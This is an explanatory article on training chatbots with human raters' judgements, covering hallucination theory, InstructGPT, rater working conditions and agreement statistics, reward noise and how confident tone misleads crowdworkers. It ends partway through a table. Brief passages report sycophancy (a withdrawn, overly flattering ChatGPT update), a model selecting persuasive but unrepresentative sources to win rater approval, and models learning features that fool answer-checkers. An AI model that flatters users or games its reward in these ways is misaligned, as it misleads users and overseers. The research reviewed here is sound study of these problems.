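# Training chatbots on human judgements of right and wrong answers

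## Three ways to train a chatbot and the signal each one uses

Developers train a chatbot in three ways: on a large body of unlabelled text, on answers that someone has supplied as correct, and on people's judgements of answers the chatbot has written. For the third method, people label each answer, for example as "correct" or "incorrect", and the developer adjusts the chatbot to give more answers of the sort they marked correct. These people are called raters, and developers pay them to judge, compare or write chatbot answers. All three methods adjust the same program, but they use different information and so differ in what they can do about false statements. A rater's label records what the rater believed, which may be false. The main question about the third method is how far raters' approval can make a chatbot factually accurate.

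### The language model and its probabilities

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by drawing from them. The pieces are words or parts of words, and engineers call them tokens. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". It draws a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the token after that, and continues until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps (the bar means "given"):

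P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An invented question makes the arithmetic concrete. Someone asks on what day of the year the Alder Street bridge opened, and the correct answer is March 12. The model opens its reply with "March" with probability 0.9 and with "I don't know" with probability 0.1. After "March" it continues with "12" one time in three and with "21" two times in three. The correct date therefore has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, the wrong date has 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and "I don't know" has 0.1. Over a thousand askings the model would give the correct date about 300 times and the wrong one about 600 times, and would decline about 100 times. (A real model would scatter some probability over other dates and other wordings, which the example leaves out.)

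"March 21" is a hallucination here, a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. "I don't know" is an abstention, a reply that leaves the question unanswered.

The model computes the probabilities from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training changes the parameters to shift the probabilities in a desired direction. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

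### Text, supplied answers and scores

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a document, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Nobody has marked the documents as true or false. Researchers class this as unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabelled data, though some prefer "self-supervised" because the next token serves as the label.

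In the bridge example, the effect of pretraining depends on what the documents contain. A local history page with the date March 12 makes the model more likely to give the correct answer, while a page with the misprint March 21 makes the wrong answer more likely in the same way and by the same amount. If no document mentions the bridge, the model still learns from other documents that a question about an opening day is usually answered with a date, which is enough for it to write one.

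Supervised fine-tuning uses answers supplied as correct. The developer pairs the question with "March 12" and trains the model to reproduce that answer. The probability of "March 12" rises from 0.3 towards 1, and the probabilities of "March 21" and "I don't know" fall. The model does not need to write anything during this process, and the training example would be the same if the model had started with a probability of 0.99 on the wrong date. The developer hopes the model will also do better on questions outside the training set.

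In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Suppose a correct date receives 1 and a wrong date receives 0. When the model answers the bridge question, it writes "March 21" six times in ten and receives 0. That reward indicates that "March 21" should become less probable, but not which answer should replace it.

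Textbooks on reinforcement learning describe this as the difference between instructive and evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback specifies the right action, whatever the learner did, while evaluative feedback rates only the action the learner chose. An answer that scores 7 could therefore be the best one available or the worst, and the learner has to try others to find out.

A label of "wrong" is evaluative, and how much information it provides depends on how many answers were possible. On a true-or-false question, it reveals the correct answer, because only one other answer exists. On a question with 365 possible dates, it leaves 364 possibilities. If all the dates were equally likely at first, learning the correct one provides log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits of information, while learning that one particular date is wrong provides log₂ (365/364), or about 0.004 bits.

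The label also doesn't determine where the probability taken from a wrong answer goes. Suppose repeated zeros lower the probability of "March 21" from 0.6 to 0. If the two remaining answers kept their ratio of three to one, the model would end up with 0.75 on the correct date and 0.25 on "I don't know", an excellent result. But the freed probability could equally go to "March 22", which a rater would then have to mark wrong too.

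"Correct" is a much more informative label than "wrong". When a question has a single right answer, a reliable "correct" label identifies it, and the developer can then save that answer and use it for supervised fine-tuning as if a person had written it. But the model has to produce the right answer before anyone can label it correct. If the model gives the correct date with probability 0.3, it will do so at least once in four attempts about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If the probability were one in a thousand, that figure would fall to about 0.4%, and almost every label would be "wrong". Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to find the answer.

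Developers use scores despite these drawbacks largely because correct answers that represent the full range of what users ask are hard to collect, and because people can often judge an answer that they would have struggled to write. Scores also apply to the answers the model actually gives, including its mistakes. Training on the correct answer "March 12" makes the model less likely to say "March 21" only as a side effect, while a score of zero for "March 21" acts on that answer directly. Developers can also score "I don't know", which would not appear in a set of examples that contains only correct dates, but they have to decide what that score should be.

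### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

False training text explains some false answers, but not all of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a well-pretrained model should be expected to make certain errors even if every sentence it trained on was true. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly available model, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

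The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting texts into valid and invalid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. For hallucinations, an error is any plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training text comes from a distribution p, which the proof assumes contains no errors. The pretrained model is q, and q(x) is the probability it gives to the text x. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text in E.

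The simpler task is the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier: accept a text if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error texts, and reject it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is then

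err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often the model's own output lands among the accepted texts and how often the training text does. When errors vastly outnumber valid texts and δ is small, the last two terms nearly vanish. What remains is the approximate form of the result: the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

The factor of two arises because the test is half valid text and half errors. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake: accepting an error or rejecting valid text. Each error text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces that error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. For the second kind of mistake, suppose a share r of the training text falls in the rejected region. Since valid text is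 only half of the test, these rejections add r/2 to the misclassification rate. The probability that the model's own output lands in the same region is within δ of r. Valid texts make up very little of that output, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output in that region consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Neither the model's output nor the true answer is ever accepted, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365,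 or 99.726%.

The theorem depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that possible errors greatly outnumber valid texts, which is true of dates and names but not of yes-or-no questions. The second is that δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. In general, a model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The theorem requires this match only in total, at a single threshold.

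Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce this. Pretraining minimises the average of −log q(x) over the training text. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the accepted texts, that average could be lowered by multiplying all their probabilities by one common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities again summed to 1. Training would therefore not yet have reached the minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is plausible for a large model. OpenAI's published measurements also provide evidence, showing that the pretrained version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

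### Facts that appear only once

The theorem reduces a question about hallucination to one about which facts a classifier can learn to check. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning other people's birthdays doesn't help a classifier check a new one.

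For such arbitrary facts, the proof gives a figure that someone could in principle count. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that appear once matters because it helps estimate how many of the facts people will ask about never appeared at all, which nobody can count directly. The proof does not claim that the model fails on the facts it saw once. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing. It works because an item taken out of a large sample will be missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once. The share of one-time items is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next item drawn will be new.

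Kalai and Vempala (2023) first applied the estimator to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but their version left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) restates their conclusion simply: a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training data. The 2025 work added questions and counted "I don't know" as a valid answer wherever it occurs in the training text. The errors remain even when that text contains many honest abstentions.

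The full statement comes with correction terms, and they are not always small. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, give it as follows. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question gets a real answer exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 7.7%, because the third term alone takes away nearly twelve percentage points. With a hundred million examples the guaranteed rate is 18%, and with ten billion it is 19.3%. "At least 20%" is thus the figure for very large collections of facts. It is also close to the best possible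 bound, since the same theorem exhibits a calibrated method whose error rate exceeds s by no more than a small term that shrinks as N grows.

Real models match this account well on country capitals. Capitals appear repeatedly in any large body of text, so s is about zero and the bound allows for perfect accuracy, and pretrained models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucination, one-time facts and calibration. The match is weaker for references to books and articles. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other papers, so the one-time share should be low, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala had already concluded that pretraining gives no statistical reason for such errors.

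The 2026 paper attributes such errors to a model representing facts badly even though the text contained them. Counting letters is the clearest example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Missing facts explain the errors about birthdays but not those about references or letter counts, so the bound is best taken as a minimum for one type of error.

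### What the bound leaves open

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. In the unseen birthday example, suppose that the training distribution always gives the true date and that "I don't know" counts as valid. The abstaining model puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution never uses, so δ is 1. Subtracting δ makes the bound negative, so it rules out no error rate. A model that recited random training documents would also make no errors if the documents were true. Both are useless as models of language, and pretraining would move away from either of them. But developers can continue training a model after pretraining.

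Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it uses a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem does establish that a model that rarely errs on arbitrary facts it never saw has to give up calibration, as the theorem defines it, and abstain where the training text would have supplied an answer.

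The bound indicates roughly what human labels can achieve. Supplying a correct answer can teach the model one person's missing birthday, but marking an invented birthday "wrong" still leaves 364 possible dates. At most, that label can be expected to make the model less likely to name a date for people it has little information about, which helps only if "I don't know" scores better than another guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of grading models score guessing higher.

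### The InstructGPT sequence of 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, is the best-known early account of all three kinds of training in one chatbot-like system. The researchers started from GPT-3, which was already pretrained, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, examples of the answer a good assistant would give, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an answer. In the last stage, the chatbot answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly,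 with no person labelling them. The contractors mostly ranked answers by overall preference, of which truthfulness was only one part, and the training favoured helpfulness when a user's request conflicted with other aims. Even so, on tasks that called for answers based only on text the user supplied, such as summaries, the resulting InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They still invented facts and failed to notice when a question rested on a false premise.

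## Collecting judgements from human raters

The developer first has to decide what to ask raters for. Raters can write a better answer, mark an existing one correct or incorrect, rate it from 1 to 7, choose between two answers, or mark each claim in an answer separately. Users also supply judgements when they press a thumbs-up button. The choice affects accuracy, because a rater may notice a false statement and have no way to record it. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it still unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias.

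### Six ways to record one mistake

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Alder Street bridge, an invented example, and it replies: "The Alder Street bridge is a steel arch over the River Fenn. It opened on March 21 and has two traffic lanes." The answer makes four claims. Three are true, but the bridge opened on March 12, not March 21. The table shows what would probably be recorded if a rater caught the mistake and the user did not.

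| Form of judgement | Work involved | Likely record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written answer | Finding the facts and composing a reply | A new description with the date March 12 |
| Correct/incorrect mark | Checking until one claim fails | "Incorrect" |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | Checking, then weighing the error against everything else | Perhaps 3, perhaps 5 |
| Choice between two answers | Reading and checking both | "Better" or "worse", depending on the other answer |
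| Marks on single claims | Checking all four claims | True, true, false, true |
| User's thumbs-up | None that the developer pays for | A thumbs-up, or nothing |

Written answers take the most work, and they are the only form here that supplies the right date. InstructGPT's contractors wrote short ones, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had invented and 88 for prompts from customers. A written answer doesn't record that the chatbot got the date wrong or the other three facts right. If the writer believes a falsehood, it goes into the training data as an example for the chatbot to copy.

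Raters can enter a correct/incorrect mark quickly, but "correct" takes more work to justify than "incorrect" because the rater must check every claim instead of finding one that is false. A hurried rater who finds nothing wrong enters the same mark as a careful one who verified every claim. The bridge answer also gets the same label as an answer with four false claims. Long answers are more likely to be marked incorrect under a strict rule. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a four-claim answer is entirely true 81% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36% of the time.

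A rating from 1 to 7 allows partial credit, but it combines truth with everything else the rater cares about. An answer with a false date and a rambling answer with no errors might both get a 5, and nobody could tell from the number which was which. Ouyang's team partly avoided this problem for InstructGPT by also collecting separate yes-or-no marks, including one for hallucination.

Raters who compare answers don't have to decide what a 5 means. Ranking several answers at once is also efficient, since a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. But a comparison records only which answer the rater preferred. Suppose the alternative is "It is a steel arch bridge with two lanes", which is true but less informative. A rater who missed the wrong date would probably choose the longer answer, and one who noticed it might still do so. If both answers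 were false, the rater would still pick one. Developers can turn many such choices into scores, but those scores also reflect only what raters preferred.

Marks on single claims preserve the most information about truth, because they show where the error is. They don't record what the answer left out, or whether several true claims together give a false impression. Longer answers also take longer to check. At two minutes a claim, the bridge answer would take eight minutes. Raters for Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites the same reporting. At that wage, three minutes cost about 70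 cents and eight minutes about $1.87, before the staffing firm's share.

Thumbs-up ratings from users cost the developer almost nothing to collect. But users usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice errors such as a wrong date. Their ratings mostly measure satisfaction. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had become too flattering after training that drew partly on such ratings.

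### InstructGPT's contractors and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave candidates a screening test. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. No part of the test directly measured whether a candidate could spot a false statement.

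The researchers revised the written instructions as the project went on and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. In an anonymous survey, the 19 contractors who responded generally said they enjoyed the work and considered the pay fair, though some found the work repetitive.

The instructions for the final evaluations defined a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should not add details that aren't in the source text, and an answer to a question with a false premise should correct the premise. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because she did not go to jail.

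However, raters had to weigh truthfulness against other aims. The researchers prioritized helpfulness while contractors were producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even then, a rater was supposed to prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A rater following this rule could notice the wrong date and still rank the four-claim bridge answer above the shorter one that is entirely true.

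The wording of instructions can also have unintended effects on the model. The researchers told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. In one reply, for example, it listed the factors that might determine what a fast cannonball does to a pumpkin.

Contractors could generally skip answers that required expertise they lacked. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

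### Agreement beyond chance

When more than one person judged the same comparison, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who took no screening test and supplied no training data, and these raters agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project about summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time.

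Raw percentages like these are hard to interpret because people who guess also agree fairly often. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept their own overall habits but handed out labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers:

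| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: correct | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each says "correct" 80% of the time, so by chance both would say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 80 answers, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.6. The same 80% agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of shared judgement when most answers get the same label.

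If raters choose between two answers with no ties, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and the InstructGPT figures then correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.45 for the training contractors and 0.55 for the separate group. The raters agreed considerably more often than chance, but many of the choices still depended on who made them. Some of that disagreement was probably legitimate, since two people can value brevity or detail differently without either being wrong.

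Kappa also does not measure accuracy. It depends only on the raters' labels, so it would stay at 0.375 whatever the truth about the 100 answers. The table does set limits on the error rate, however. Each answer is either correct or not, so exactly one rater is wrong whenever the two disagree. The 20 disagreements therefore account for 20 errors among the 200 labels, which gives an average error rate of 10% if the raters were right every time they agreed. If they were both wrong every time they agreed, the 80 agreements would add 160 errors and raise the rate to 90%.

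Raters are often wrong for the same reasons. Two people who look up the Alder Street bridge may find the same page with the misprinted date, and both will approve "March 21". Instructions can also produce shared errors. A developer could raise kappa by telling raters to accept any answer that gives a complete date, but the labels would become less accurate.

### Project Lily and other rating work since 2023

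By 2026 OpenAI was using far more raters than the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents seen by the news site 404 Media to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies generated by ChatGPT. Writing the summary should help the contractor notice a reply that answers the wrong question, but it doesn't involve checking facts.

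The standard in one of the instruction guides is "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. Accuracy is one of several criteria, so a high rating doesn't by itself mean that anyone checked the facts.

The contractors don't see usernames, but a summary of what the user has asked about before sometimes appears above the prompt. OpenAI runs the conversations through a filter that removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can remove too little, which is a privacy problem, or too much. Removing too much could make rating harder, because a reply that depends on the missing detail is hard to check.

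OpenAI's contractors are not supposed to use AI for this work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several lost their jobs for doing so, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The ban matters for accuracy because a rater who pastes in a chatbot's judgement does not check the answer independently. If that chatbot and the model being trained share a false belief, the label will confirm it.

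Other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection tools, which are deemed unreliable, or reveal what made them suspicious. These checks are meant to catch AI-written judgements, so they can miss a false judgement that a person writes slowly and in their own words. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This single anonymous account doesn't show how common sabotage is.

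Reporting on Google has focused more on what happens when a question is beyond the rater's knowledge. Bloomberg reported in 2023, as quoted by OSnews, that Bard raters were assessing answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report of December 2024, described a change in the guidelines for raters of Gemini, Bard's successor, at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. The guidelines had told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new version read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

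One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass an item to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems are working. That is a reasonable defence for judgements about formatting. But when an answer recommends a medication dose, an analyst who ignores the rater's note will mistake a favourable rating of the layout for an endorsement of the dose.

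The scale of the work makes it hard to supervise raters as closely as Ouyang's team supervised its contractors. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate, from someone who works with the GlobalLogic raters, that as many as 12,000 people do AI work for Google through seven to ten contracting firms. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, US data workers' complaints include time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. Both sources side with the workers, but these problems can directly affect whether a label is right.

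Less is public about Anthropic's raters. The company confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that the review covers users who have opted in and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first.

### Gold questions, experts and visible sources

Developers can test raters with gold questions, which are items whose correct label they already know. They mix these into the ordinary work so that raters can't tell which answers count as a test. If a rater has to label at least 16 of 20 gold questions correctly, someone who guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" will pass about 0.6% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time will pass about 96% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time will pass about 63% of the time. A test of this length therefore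 catches nearly everyone who guesses, but it can't reliably separate good raters from mediocre ones.

Checking raters against questions with known answers favours questions that are easy to settle, because someone has to establish the answers first. Getting every national capital right is little evidence that a rater can judge a drug dose. A saboteur who recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and give false judgements on the rest. If the developer has recorded a wrong answer, the test penalises the raters who answered correctly.

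Hiring experts addresses missing knowledge more directly, if their expertise matches the question. Mercor describes its contractors as experts hired for their judgement. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the platform Outlier approached a recent journalism graduate for a "writing expert" role. A journalist may be good at judging prose and checking claims, but has no special knowledge of medication doses. Even a specialist in bridges wouldn't know when the Alder Street bridge opened, so a rater checking that date needs the right document more than a qualification.

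Two early systems supplied sources along with their answers. One was OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and collect passages as references. Raters saw these passages when they compared answers, so they could check whether a source supported a claim without doing the research themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those written by its human demonstrators 56% of the time, but the experiment didn't isolate how many mistakes the references helped them avoid. The researchers also warned that the method gives a model an incentive to select passages that raters will find convincing, even if the passages don't fairly represent the evidence.

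*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which attached an exact quotation from a web page to each answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite's answers met both conditions on 80% of a selection of real search queries and on 67% of a selection of questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations. Raters can check whether a quotation supports an answer by reading a few lines, so this check suits people who have three minutes and no specialist training.

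The weakness is that a supported claim can still be false. When the researchers asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The bridge example has the same problem, though it is less obvious. A rater who saw the local history page would spot the wrong date in seconds, but if the same rater saw the misprinted page instead, they would be following the instructions correctly by marking "March 21" as supported.

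## Estimating how often raters approve wrong answers

Raters who label answers "correct" or "incorrect" can mistakenly approve a false answer or reject a true one. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these mistakes. If 70% of a chatbot's answers are true, a rater who approves every answer is right 70% of the time, but the chatbot learns nothing from their labels because true and false answers get the same reward. A developer who wants to know how useful the labels are has to estimate the rate of each mistake separately.

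### From error rates to rewards

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are true, and raters approve 95% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| False answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| All answers | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

About 15% of the approved answers are false (120 of 785), and about 16% of the rejected ones are true (35 of 215). These shares depend on how often the chatbot is right as well as on the raters, so approval is least reliable on the subjects where the chatbot most needs correcting. On a subject where only 30% of its answers are true, the same raters would approve 285 true answers and 280 false ones out of 1,000, so about half of the approved answers would be false. On a subject where 90% are true, about 4.5% of the approved answers would be false.

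If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a true answer receives 0.95 on average and a false one 0.40. With perfect raters the gap would be 1. Here it is

P(approved | true) − P(approved | false) = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to work out how J affects reinforcement learning. In the model, wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. In their theory, a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the final result, so raters with a J of 0.55 would be good enough.

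The theory assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic answer-checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Models often tolerate random errors well. In one of the studies, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. However, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer such as its wording, can do more damage because a model can learn to produce that feature.

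Very different raters can produce the same average. Suppose 40% of false answers fool every rater and the other 60% fool none. The average gap is still 0.55, but for the answers that fool every rater it is 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, so training pushes slightly towards the false answer. The misprinted bridge date would be an example if every rater relied on it.

A developer can measure the two rates with gold questions, but needs many of them. If raters approve 20 of 50 answers known to be false, the estimated approval rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 5 points requires about 370 false answers. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time has to write over 1,200 answers to supply that many, and someone has to check them all thoroughly.

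### Majority votes

Hiring three raters per answer and taking the majority label is the obvious remedy. If each rater approves an answer with probability p, independently of the others, the majority approves it with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two raters can approve, and the second covers all three approving. The table compares this rule with a stricter one.

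| Rule | True answers approved | False answers approved, if each rater approves 40% | False answers approved, if each rater approves 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 35% | 65% |
| All three must approve | 86% | 6% | 22% |

If each rater approves 40% of false answers, using a majority vote of three triples the labelling bill but removes only about one in eight of the wrong approvals. If each approves 60%, the vote increases wrong approvals because most raters share the mistake. The difference widens with more raters, and a majority vote of eleven would approve about 25% of false answers in the first case and 75% in the second.

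Requiring all three to approve works much better in both cases, but it rejects 14% of true answers. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson used a related rule with automatic measures of factual consistency instead of people. They kept a pair of summaries for training only if every measure scored the same one higher. Training on these pairs improved factual consistency in models of several types and sizes.

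Raters' errors are not fully independent, because some falsehoods are more convincing than others. Suppose half the false answers are obvious and fool 20% of raters, and the other half are convincing and fool 60%. The average is still 40%, but a majority of three would approve about 38% of the false answers, rather than the 35% expected if all were equally convincing. The majority would also approve more of the convincing half than a single rater does. Automatic judges' errors are not fully independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

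### Confident wording and the crowdworkers of 2023

Raters seem prone to believing confident prose. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers through the research platform Prolific to judge 900 texts. Four language models (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two of Cohere's Command models) had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. The texts summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions.

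One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claiming abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, false statements, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets negligible weights to zero, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

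That low weight could mean that raters didn't mind false statements or that they didn't notice them. The agreement figures suggest that failing to notice them was at least part of the reason. On Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, the error-markers scored 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are obvious from the text, but a false statement can look true until someone checks it. The instructions told the error-markers to use Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of texts and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

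Crowdworkers' general impressions also affected their judgements of fact. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly rated these texts lower over 97% of the time. They also marked them as less factual, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

For a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that changed the models' tone. One told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 for each type of error themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported these rates of factual error:

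| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

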